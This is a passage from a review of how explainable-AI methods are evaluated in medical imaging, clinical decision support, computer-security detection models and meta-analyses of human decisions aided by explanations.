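Other choices affect the overlap score. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measures overlap with the whole lungs, which the study team outlined, rather than with diseased areas. A heatmap spread evenly over both lungs would score well on that measure but poorly on one based on lesions. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap varied substantially between five training runs that differed only in the network's random starting values.

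None of these scores measures fidelity. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the example of a brain-scan dataset where a model can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A faithful heatmap of a model that did this would score badly for overlap with the tumour.

Researchers can test both properties on the same heatmap. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) checks whether the overlap is greater than that of shifted and random boxes, whether the heatmap matches radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the model's output. Ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three tests, but every vision-language model tested (a type that takes both images and text) failed at least one.

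Overlap is also an imperfect substitute for a doctor's opinion. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated with overlap (IoU) at only 0.46 and 0.43.

### Five methods on four sets of patient records

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods on four public healthcare tables. The largest, on caesarean births, has 26,284 rows. The others cover diabetic eye disease (1,151 rows), breast cancer (569) and early diabetes (520).

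SHAP, LIME and Anchors all explained the same random forest, with Anchors producing if-then rules. The other two methods are models with built-in explanations. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds up a readable curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, and TabNet is a neural network that selects features for each case.

The team used six metrics, but only two of them apply to all five methods:

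- Fidelity is how closely the explanation reproduces the model's output (SHAP and LIME only).
- Simplicity is the number of features or rule conditions in the explanation.
- Consistency is how similarly two methods rank the top features (SHAP, LIME and TabNet).
- Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the researchers add slight random noise to the patient's data.
- Precision is how often the model gives the same prediction for other patients who fit the rule (Anchors only).
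- Coverage is the share of patients who fit the rule (Anchors only).

No method won throughout. These are the main results for the methods that score features:

| Result | Caesarean births | Eye disease | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fidelity of LIME | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Fewest features, counting scores above 10% of the highest | LIME (1.8) | TabNet (6.1) | TabNet (6.2) | SHAP (8.9) |
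| Fewest features, counting scores above 1% of the highest | TabNet (5.5) | TabNet (9.9) | TabNet (7.4) | LIME (10.0) |
| Least change under noise | EBM | TabNet | TabNet | EBM |
| Rank correlation of LIME and SHAP | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Qureshi and colleagues point out that SHAP's scores for tree-based models always add up to the model's output, so its perfect fidelity was guaranteed. One set of SHAP scores for the loan applicant ranked her repayment record first and the other ranked it last, but both would have perfect fidelity by this metric.

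TabNet's wins on the breast cancer and early diabetes tables mean little because it classified only 43% and 40% of the cases correctly, respectively, although each task has just two possible answers. Its explanations on breast cancer were short and almost perfectly stable, but the predictions they explained were usually wrong.

On its strictest setting, Anchors produced rules for eye disease with a precision of 96%, but the average rule had 17 conditions and covered about 1% of patients. For breast cancer, the average rule had 2.4 conditions and covered 18%.

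The robustness results are harder to interpret. The team added tiny amounts of noise without considering what each column means, so a patient's sex might change from 1 to 1.01. The team therefore warns against treating the scores as evidence of stability under realistic changes in a patient. One of the paper's examples also looks like a mistake. It gives Anchors rules for the same patient before and after the noise, but the first requires an age of 47.5 or less and the second an age over 58. Such slight noise cannot add ten years to a patient's age, so the robustness scores for Anchors may be unreliable.

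Qureshi and colleagues recommend different methods for different purposes, such as SHAP for auditing tree-based models and Anchors for precise rules about small groups. This is sensible advice for developers, but the study involved no clinicians, so it can't show which explanations would help them.

### What the decision-support studies evaluated

Abbas and colleagues counted how the 62 studies in their review evaluated explanations:

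| Evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | 16 |
| Case studies assessed by clinical experts | 12 |
| Consistency | 10 |
| Clinicians' ratings of trust or agreement | 9 |
| Overlap with marked areas | 6 |

Even the most common measure appeared in only about a quarter of the studies. The same name can also refer to different measures. Abbas and colleagues define "consistency" as stability when the input changes slightly. Qureshi and colleagues call that "robustness" and use "consistency" for agreement between methods.

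Only 18 of the 62 studies reported clinical validation, which could mean physicians' feedback, a usability test or a hospital pilot, so the figure does not show that 18 systems improved care. The shares for the whole field may be even lower, because the reviewers excluded studies that scored below five on a ten-point checklist, which gave one point for testing fidelity and another for involving clinicians or other users.

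The review also reports that clinicians' trust was 12–18 percentage points higher in studies that combined accurate models with a fidelity of at least 0.85. This is weak evidence that fidelity builds trust, because only nine studies had such ratings and a fidelity of 0.85 can mean different things in different studies. Despite the word "meta-analysis" in its title, the review did not pool the studies' effects.

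### The 42 studies with medical professionals

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed only studies in which medical professionals evaluated the explanations. Their search of five databases for papers from 2018 to 2023 returned 5,295 results. After removing duplicates, they screened 4,044 titles and abstracts, read 102 papers in full and kept 42. Most of these studies had ten participants or fewer.

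| Feature of the study | Studies out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Participants made real decisions about patient data | 18 |
| Participants did a stand-in task, such as rating the explanation | 24 |
| Researchers assessed the explanation with no alternative | 16 |
| No statistical test | 29 |
| Plan registered in advance | 0 |
| Location of the study unclear | 29 |
| Authors reported a positive effect | 21 |
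| Authors reported a mixed effect | 14 |

Of the remaining seven studies, six had unclear effects and one had an effect that was not positive.

The studies also measured different things. The most common topics were usefulness and the joint performance of clinician and AI, with 14 studies each, so at most 91 of the 861 possible pairs of studies (11%) could be compared on usefulness. Some questionnaires included two nearly identical questions. For example, one asked participants whether the prediction was reasonable and whether its explanation was reasonable.

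Babakov and colleagues argue that the lack of comparisons and statistical tests has led to overly optimistic conclusions. Their breakdown of the results, which leaves out the one study without a positive effect, gives only limited support for this:

| Type of study | Studies | Reported a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation assessed with no alternative | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| Professionals with the tool compared with professionals alone | 12 | 6 (50%) |
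| New explanation method compared with existing ones | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| No statistical test | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| Statistical test | 13 | 6 (46%) |

The gap in reported success between studies with and without a statistical test is too small to mean much, since one more positive result among the 13 studies with a test would have closed it. Studies with no alternative for comparison did not report success more often than the others. The success rate was highest in the nine studies where researchers compared their own new method with existing ones. These researchers had an interest in the result, but nine studies are too few to show that this influenced them.

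Readers of these studies have little protection against bias. Without a plan registered in advance, nobody can check whether researchers measured five outcomes and reported the best two. Fifteen of the 21 positive studies had no statistical test, and without one a reader can't easily tell a real preference among eight doctors from chance. The counts don't show how many of the positive results are wrong. They are based on researchers' descriptions of their own results, and they leave out unpublished studies.

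Only two studies in the breakdown isolated the effect of the explanation by comparing AI with explanations to AI without them.

### Whether explanations raise clinicians' trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Five reported a rise, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. In the abstract, they count one of those three among the studies with no effect, but in the discussion they say it reached no conclusion.

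The studies measured trust in very different ways. Six of them show the range:

| Result | Participants | What counted as trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 295 physicians | Intention to use AI, on a five-point scale |
| Rise | 86 radiographers | Self-rating on a ten-point scale |
| No effect | 13 radiologists | Confidence score on a six-point scale |
| No effect | 223 physicians | Self-rating on a seven-point scale |
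| No effect or no conclusion | 2 physicians | A score calculated from impression and confidence |
| Mixed | 41 physicians and pharmacists | Five-point scale and interviews |

"Five out of ten" gives the study of two physicians the same weight as the study of 295. The larger study, a survey, found that physicians were more inclined to trust AI if they considered its results explainable, but it did not show that adding an explanation would increase their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or higher.

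Counting trust results can also obscure more useful findings. In the study of 223 physicians, explanations did not noticeably affect trust, but physicians who were not radiologists diagnosed X-rays more accurately with them. In the study of 41 physicians and pharmacists, explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them spot incorrect ones, so an increase in trust would have been a bad result.

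Later papers can make such findings sound more general than they are. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) states, citing the review, that 70% of physicians agreed that explanations had increased their trust. The figure comes from only one of the ten studies, an online survey of pathologists.

### Whether diagnoses improve

A newer review covers diagnosis as well as trust. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, with a median of ten clinicians per study. Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, the share with positive results was:

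| Outcome | Positive results |
|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness | 20 of 22 |
| Understanding | 25 of 33 |
| Trust | 24 of 33 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 23 of 34 |
| Safety, such as not following wrong advice | 2 of 6 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions probably overstates what explanations contributed. In one of the review's positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The review presents the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but it also reports that the 0.8 percentage points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant.

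The order of the readings can have a similar effect. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read scans first without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. They had already read the same scans once, so some of the gain may have come from practice or memory.

Results from real clinical work are rare. When 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine care, they did not change their diagnoses. In another study, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that explanations sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

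Ud Din and colleagues consider example-based explanations more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people, in which altered images showing what would have changed the prediction scored better for trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heatmap. But the participants were not experts, and the outcomes were ratings.

The review rates about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians received this rating automatically, so the figure partly reflects small samples rather than other design flaws.

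### Should medicine test patient outcomes instead?

None of the 51 studies measured whether patients fared better. Some researchers argue that medicine should test patient outcomes, and that explanations are a distraction. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides. One argument against requiring explanations is that clinicians don't need a detailed one for each recommendation if they are satisfied that the tool is accurate and reliable. Another is that people can trust a treatment without understanding its mechanism. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

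Hekler and Buettner note that most diagnostic AI in use gives no explanation, including an eye-screening system deployed at more than 1,000 US sites. Evidence on outcomes is also scarce. Of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 22 had been validated in randomised trials.

Patients' preferences depend on how researchers ask. In a dermatology survey, patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy. When members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between the two for healthcare, 86–92% chose accuracy.

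The main reply is that explanations have uses a trial can't replace. Abbas and colleagues describe them as a safety check that can catch data errors before a procedure, reveal unexpected behaviour during it and help investigators find the cause if something goes wrong. A trial measures an average effect on the patients who took part, but it can't show why the model failed one of them or guarantee that the model will work at a hospital with different equipment.

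The safety argument justifies giving explanations to developers and investigators, but it doesn't show that a heatmap helps a doctor. Researchers need to test the safety claim separately, for example by planting known faults in a model and counting how many an investigator finds with and without explanations. The outcomes-first argument is right that researchers need to measure care to show that explanations improve it.

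Such a trial would have to compare AI with explanations to AI alone, and the difference may be small. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cancers with AI alone and 9% when it gives explanations. A trial would need about 13,500 patients with cancer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial comparing AI to no AI would need only about 680 per group if AI cut missed cancers from 15% to 10%. Experiments like the one with neurosurgeons are a cheaper first step, because they can show whether an explanation changes diagnoses before anyone pays for a trial with patients.

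## Studies in computer security

Medical researchers can compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline on the same scan. Security researchers seldom have anything similar, because few datasets of malware or network traffic have the malicious parts marked by an analyst. They rely heavily on computed metrics instead, and several teams have taken their criteria from one 2019 paper.

The data also make explanations harder to test. An Android app can contain half a million instructions, and removing one may break the program. A network traffic record contains values such as duration, protocol and packet size, and some combinations can't occur on a real network. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) lists efficiency first among the qualities an explanation needs, because security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's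 networks, have to identify threats quickly. An attacker may also read the explanations or try to distort them, so adding detail doesn't always make an explanation safer.

### Who the explanations are for

For *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in security), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) read more than 300 papers and classified 75. They divide users into model users (such as analysts), model designers and adversaries. They also distinguish four purposes, which are helping model users decide, helping designers check a model, testing the explanations themselves, and attacking.

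Of the classified studies, 58% were meant to assist model users and 22.3% to support model designers. Only 14% of cases included a user study, but it is unclear whether that means 14% of all 75 studies (about ten) or of those meant to assist model users (about six). Nadeem and colleagues chose the 75 studies to represent each problem area, so the percentages describe their selection and not the whole field. Other surveys counted different kinds of papers, so their percentages can't be compared with the 14%.

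*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) compared five earlier intrusion-detection studies that used SHAP or LIME. Two had tested whether the explanations were stable, and one had measured how much computation they required. Tolay picked these studies to show a gap in the research, so they may not be typical.

### Six criteria for security

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, proposed the criteria that later teams borrowed. The first two are general, and the other four are meant for security:

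| Criterion | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | How fast does the model's score fall as researchers remove the top-ranked features? |
| Descriptive sparsity | Do most features get scores near zero? |
| Completeness | Does the method give a usable explanation for every possible input? |
| Stability | Does it name the same top features when it runs again on the same input? |
| Efficiency | Does the explanation arrive without delaying the expert's work? |
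| Robustness | Does the explanation still reflect the prediction when an attacker alters the input? |

The team rebuilt four security systems. Drebin+ detects Android malware from thousands of features, such as the permissions an app requests. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features. DAMD also detects Android malware, but it reads an app's raw instructions. VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code.

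The team then compared six explanation methods. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (a variant of LIME designed for security) use only a model's inputs and outputs. The other three require access to the inside of the neural network. Gradients measures how steeply the output changes with each input, and Integrated Gradients adds up these slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

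These are the averages over the four systems:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (1 is best) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
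| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME for people without access to the model's internals. They rated all six methods weak on robustness based on earlier literature, without running their own attacks.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also failed on completeness, because they get little information when hardly any of their altered copies change the model's answer. Few features mark an app as malicious, so random changes seldom turn a harmless app into one that Drebin+ flags. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. The team found that an explanation could sometimes work if at least 5% of the altered copies changed class, but this happened for only 31% of the harmless apps.

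The stability scores depend partly on the settings. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies per explanation, although a DAMD input can have about 520,000 instructions. LIME's stability was 0.04 on DAMD and between 0.45 and 0.48 on the other three systems. Patel gave LIME 5,000 altered copies for a model with 12 features and got nearly the same ranking from run to run. The other three methods were certain to get perfect scores because they involve no random sampling.

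### Why a ranking made on images may differ

Warnecke and colleagues included only methods that work on all the common types of neural network used in security. They therefore excluded Grad-CAM, which is popular for images but needs a convolutional network.

The value of sparsity also differs between code and images. An analyst can take in a whole picture at once but can't read half a million instructions. On DAMD, Integrated Gradients marked almost every instruction as irrelevant and still had the best descriptive accuracy, so the analyst got a short, useful list. In a photograph, a few scattered pixels could be harder to understand than one large patch.

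Removing a feature also means something different for apps than for images. In Drebin+, setting a permission to zero represents an app that doesn't request it, which is normal. Setting a pixel to zero turns it black, and a black pixel may look like part of an object. Researchers who apply LIME to images often group the pixels into patches, which leaves far fewer features to score than there are instructions in an app.

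Even within security, a ranking of features may not carry over from one study to another. Warnecke and colleagues found that counts of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations of malicious PDF files, which made sense because JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in another review titled *SoK*, trained a similar network on the same type of PDF data, with the same 135 features. The ten features that Integrated Gradients ranked highest in their study included no JavaScript counts, and the top three concerned the position of images. The two teams may have prepared the features differently, chosen different reference values or trained networks that learned different rules.

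### Recent evaluations of intrusion detection

The fields in a network record constrain one another. For example, a flag that exists only in TCP must be zero for other protocols, and the largest packet can't be smaller than the average one. Explanation methods that alter records at random can break these constraints, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats traffic that could never occur.

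*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) presents versions of four explanation methods that take account of such rules. The new version of LIME repairs each altered record before passing it to the model. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both compare an input with a reference input, and their new versions differ mainly in using a real training record as the reference instead of zeros. The team tested the methods on four public datasets (NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018) with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost.

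To measure faithfulness, the team replaced top-ranked features with their averages and calculated how well the feature scores matched the effect on the model. These are the average correlations for the neural network:

| Method | Standard version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

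SHAP still ranked first, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT swapped places. LIME's lower score doesn't prove that the new version explains the model worse. Replacing a feature with its average can itself create an impossible record, so the metric may give higher scores to explanations of how the model handles such records.

Standard LIME produced the same top features on every run in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. With the protocol-aware version, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575. That version changes both the sampling and the repair of records, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

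El-Mahmoud and colleagues used criteria similar to those in the earlier study by Warnecke and colleagues. Both teams measured sparsity, agreement between runs, running time and the effect of replacing top features. Only El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much explanations changed when they attacked the model and repaired the altered records. They did not score completeness.

Even the shared criteria have different formulas. Suppose two runs each name ten features and have five in common. Warnecke and colleagues divide five by ten, the length of one list, to get 0.5. El-Mahmoud and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides five by the 15 distinct features across both lists to get 0.33. The 0.575 reported by El-Mahmoud and colleagues is therefore not on the same scale as the 0.353 that LIME scored in 2019.

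Another framework, E-XAI, kept all six original names: descriptive accuracy, sparsity, stability, efficiency, robustness and completeness. According to CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, E-XAI applies these criteria to SHAP and LIME across three intrusion datasets and seven types of model. The code has been released as a baseline for other teams.

Running time depends on the model as well as the explanation method. Tolay used a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models on CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from connected devices such as cameras. Explaining 5,000 records took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, so SHAP could correctly be described as slow in one paper and fast in another. XGBoost was also the better detector overall, but small changes to a record altered its list of top features more than the random forest's.

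The same study found that about 55% of the valid records in this dataset were exact duplicates. If researchers divide the records at random, many test records will also be in the training set, which can make a model look better than it is. Two teams could therefore name the same dataset but test on quite different data if only one removed the duplicates.

### One name for several measurements

Pawlicki and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the necessity of the multiple metrics for assessing explainable AI*, reviewed metrics with a focus on cybersecurity and tested a selection of explanation methods with them. Dembinsky and colleagues report that the review covers 86 metrics. Pawlicki and colleagues acknowledge that having many metrics improves understanding, but they report "metric duplication, inefficacy, and confusion" and call for standardized evaluation. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova,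 Pawlicki and colleagues found papers that used the same metric name for different calculations, and others that used different names for the same property.

Both problems are easy to find in intrusion detection. "Stability" has at least four meanings:

| Study | What "stability" means |
|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | The top features stay the same when the method runs again |
| Tolay | The explanation stays similar after a small change to the record that leaves the predicted class unchanged |
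| *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) | Alerts from the same class of attack get similar explanations |
| *UNAD+* (2026) | Explanations look broadly consistent to the researchers on repeated inspection and after small changes |

Integrated Gradients always gets a perfect score on the first measure, but this doesn't indicate how well it does on the other three. High similarity within a class of attack may even be undesirable if the attacks work in different ways.

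The term "fidelity" causes the same problem. *UNAD+* uses it in Stefanowski's sense, for how often a simple decision tree gives the same answer as the random forest it imitates, and reports a result above 99%. The paper also uses LIME to explain single predictions, but the fidelity figure doesn't cover those explanations and would be the same even if LIME had named the wrong features every time. It therefore doesn't show that they are better than the explanations with a correlation of 0.63 in the study by El-Mahmoud and colleagues.

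Conversely, "descriptive accuracy" in one study and "faithfulness" in another can both refer to the effect of replacing the top features, so a reader who searched for only one term would miss studies that use the other.

### Studies with analysts

Bhusal and colleagues showed explanations to two security experts, each with more than ten years' experience. One reviewed explanations of why a model had flagged a sequence of ten events in a system log. Several methods ranked the first event, the receipt of a block of data, as the most important. The expert thought that this event should not have been chosen at all and that a process terminating should have ranked first. The other expert examined explanations for PDF malware and said they would use only those that ranked the position of images first.

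These reactions measure plausibility, not fidelity, because the model may have relied on the event that the first expert rejected. The study also used only one expert per task, so it can't show how much analysts agree.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) has a more controlled design. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. Each participant handled 16 alerts, four in each of four explanation styles, and the researchers varied the order of the styles. They recorded accuracy, time, mental effort and trust.

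This design gives only 48 decisions by working analysts for each style. If they got 36 right (75%), the 95% confidence interval would run from 61% to 85%. An accurate interval would probably be wider, because only 12 people made those decisions. A study of this size could detect a large difference between two styles but would easily miss one of five percentage points.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) also measures how accurately and quickly participants investigate alerts, but it makes different comparisons and so answers a different question. Some participants work alone, some use an AI assistant once, and others use it repeatedly. The assistant's SHAP scores are only part of the help it gives, so a gain over working alone would not show what the scores contributed.

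Other papers make claims about analysts without testing any analysts. *PROVEX* (2025) has "Enhancing SOC Analyst Trust" in its title, where SOC stands for security operations centre, but it assesses the usefulness of its explanations through peer feedback and its own case study of one attack.

An explanation can also fail because of where and how it appears. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites recent survey work that found the value of explanations depends on how well they fit analysts' existing workflow. The main obstacles were poor integration with other tools, formats that don't match security concepts, and delays during live investigations. A metric computed on a stored dataset can measure the delay, but not the poor integration or mismatched formats.

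### Whether the criteria suit other fields

Most of Warnecke's criteria also apply outside security. Five of the six closely match criteria in the general list of Dembinsky and colleagues: fidelity, parsimony, coverage, consistency and efficiency. For example, a bank that has to give reasons to every rejected applicant needs completeness, and it needs agreement between runs so that a customer who asks twice gets the same explanation. Only robustness against a deliberate attacker is clearly more important in security than elsewhere, although banks may face the same problem from fraudsters.

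The formulas are harder to transfer to other fields. A zero can mean that an app lacks a permission, but a living patient can't have a blood pressure of zero, so a hospital would need a different way to remove a feature. Even the original paper sets no fixed limit for efficiency, because the acceptable time depends on the expert's workflow. Five seconds per explanation may be too slow for an analyst with hundreds of alerts, but it doesn't matter for a letter explaining a loan decision.

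The rule-checking used by El-Mahmoud and colleagues may be the most useful idea for other fields. Medical and financial records also have rules. For example, a patient's lowest heart rate can't exceed the highest, and a loan applicant's years of employment can't exceed her age. Researchers in any field could list such rules and report, alongside the fidelity score, the share of altered records that break them.

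## Combining results from different studies

A bank deciding whether to show its loan officers explanations of an AI's advice would find one combined estimate of their effect more useful than twenty separate experiments. Meta-analysis can produce that estimate, but only from studies that measure the same thing. Most explainable-AI studies don't meet this condition, and several recent medical reviews did not pool them. Existing meta-analyses suggest that adding explanations to an AI's advice improves decisions only slightly.

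### What pooling requires

Results can be combined only if the studies make the same comparison, such as AI with explanations against AI alone. A study without a comparison group can't contribute an effect estimate.

The outcome must also fit on one scale. If every study reports the share of correct decisions, an analyst can average the gains in percentage points. If the studies measure the same outcome on different scales, the analyst usually calculates a standardized mean difference:

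effect = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. An effect of 0.5 means that explanations shifted the average by half a standard deviation.

Each paper must also report the spread of its results, either as a standard deviation or as a figure from which one can be calculated, such as a confidence interval. The analyst needs the spread to calculate the effect size and to decide how much weight to give each study. Suppose two studies both find an effect of 0.25, one with 50 people in each group and the other with 400. Their 95% confidence intervals are −0.14 to 0.64 and 0.11 to 0.39, and the larger study gets about eight times the weight.

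### A worked example

Three invented papers test explanations with loan officers:

| Paper | Result | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76% of decisions correct | 70% with AI alone | 6 points, or 0.50 if the standard deviation is 12 points |
| Second | Usefulness rated 4.2 out of 5 | Nothing | None |
| Third | Trust rated 5.1 out of 7, standard deviation 1.2 | 4.8 with AI alone | (5.1 − 4.8) / 1.2 = 0.25 |

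The second paper yields no effect because the officers might also have given the AI 4.2 without explanations.

An analyst could average the other two effects and get 0.38, but that number would measure neither accuracy nor trust, because standardizing removes the units without making the outcomes the same. The bank would welcome more accurate decisions, but more trust could do harm if the model is often wrong. The first paper belongs in a meta-analysis of accuracy, and the third belongs in one of trust if the other studies' questionnaires measure the same kind of trust.

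### Medical reviews that did not pool

Ud Din and colleagues, who reviewed clinicians' evaluations of explanations for medical images, judged a meta-analysis infeasible. Three other reviews from 2026 also did not include one: *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues); *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues), which covers imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation; and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik).

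| Review | Studies | Stated obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ud Din and colleagues | 51 | Different types of image, specialties, explanations, designs and outcomes |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 14 | Different clinical tasks, explanation targets and metrics, and marks of differing detail |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | 36 | Different tasks, models, datasets and endpoints |
| Shiddik | 70 | No study suitable for meta-analysis, and no standard metric for interpretability |

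The mammography review illustrates these obstacles. One study found hit rates of 0.30 to 0.41 for Grad-CAM and two related methods, counting a hit when the hottest point of a heatmap fell on a lesion. A second found hit rates of 0.64 and 0.56 for two other kinds of map. A third reported that 60–64% of an area overlapped with the known lesion. Pesapane and colleagues say these results can't be pooled directly. The third study used a different measure, and the first two tested different methods.

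A single hit rate is also not an effect, because it doesn't compare anything. The first study does include a comparison, in which Grad-CAM scored 0.11 higher than Grad-CAM++ on the same images. An analyst could pool that difference if other teams had compared the same two methods.

The 70 studies in Shiddik's review are weak evidence about what researchers could pool. The review's table of representative studies includes other reviews, one covering 448 articles and another 89 studies. A review has no participants of its own, and pooling it with the studies it covers would count some results twice.

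*From black-box prediction to transparent insight* (Li and Li, 2026) is a narrative review of liver cancer models that read scans, search for biomarkers, predict responses to treatment and forecast survival. Li and Li did not set out to pool the studies' results, so the absence of a pooled result isn't a finding about the studies.

Abbas and colleagues called their 2025 review a meta-analysis, but they did not pool effects, for much the same reasons. Instead, they calculated the share of studies that followed various practices, with confidence intervals. For clinical validation, the interval is 19% to 41%. These shares indicate how common each practice is, but not whether explanations help anyone.

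The obstacles in the table are good reasons not to pool a whole collection, but a subset of matching studies might still be suitable. Ud Din's collection offers few candidates, since Ud Din and colleagues classified only 12 of its 51 studies as controlled experiments. Only one of the 51 both assigned people at random to separate groups and calculated in advance how many participants it needed.

### Pooled effects on decisions

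Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) were the first to pool experiments on decisions made with explanations, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They judged 33 of 393 articles relevant. They then kept only experiments in which people chose between categories, the experimenters reported average accuracy, and each participant worked under one condition. They also dropped papers with missing figures, which left nine articles.

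The newest meta-analysis, by Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, applied similar rules to a larger literature and kept 27 articles. One article can contain several experiments, and each experiment can test several explanations, so there are more comparisons than articles:

| Explanations compared with | Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Participants | Effect (95% interval) | I² |
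|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 11 | 999 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| AI alone | Haag | 68 | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| No help | Schemmer and colleagues | 33 | 5,083 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| No help | Haag | 38 | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, Haag's effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one percentage point over AI alone. The effect of 0.52 is a gain of about six points over no help, but it includes the benefit of the AI's advice.

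I² is the share of the variation between results that chance alone doesn't explain. It comes from a quantity called Q, which adds up the squared distances of the results from their average and gives precise results more weight. If only chance separated the results, Q would be about one less than the number of comparisons. For the 11 comparisons in the first row, Q is 23.24, so:

I² = (23.24 − 10) / 23.24 = 57%

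More than half of the variation therefore seems to come from real differences between the experiments. I² doesn't show how large those differences are, because it also rises when studies are more precise. A prediction interval is more informative because it estimates the range of true effects to expect in other studies. For explanations compared with AI alone, Schemmer and colleagues report an interval of −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could help noticeably in one setting and do harm in another.

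Haag's small positive effect is also less certain than its interval suggests. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. By type of explanation, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

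Removing five unusual results cut I² from 50% to 15% and left the effect at 0.10. Most of the comparisons therefore agree on a small effect, but the unusual results may come from the settings where explanations matter most. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts doing a real manufacturing task had a median error rate five times lower with heatmaps than with a black-box AI. A small average effect is compatible with that result, but a bank shouldn't expect a similar gain without testing its own system.

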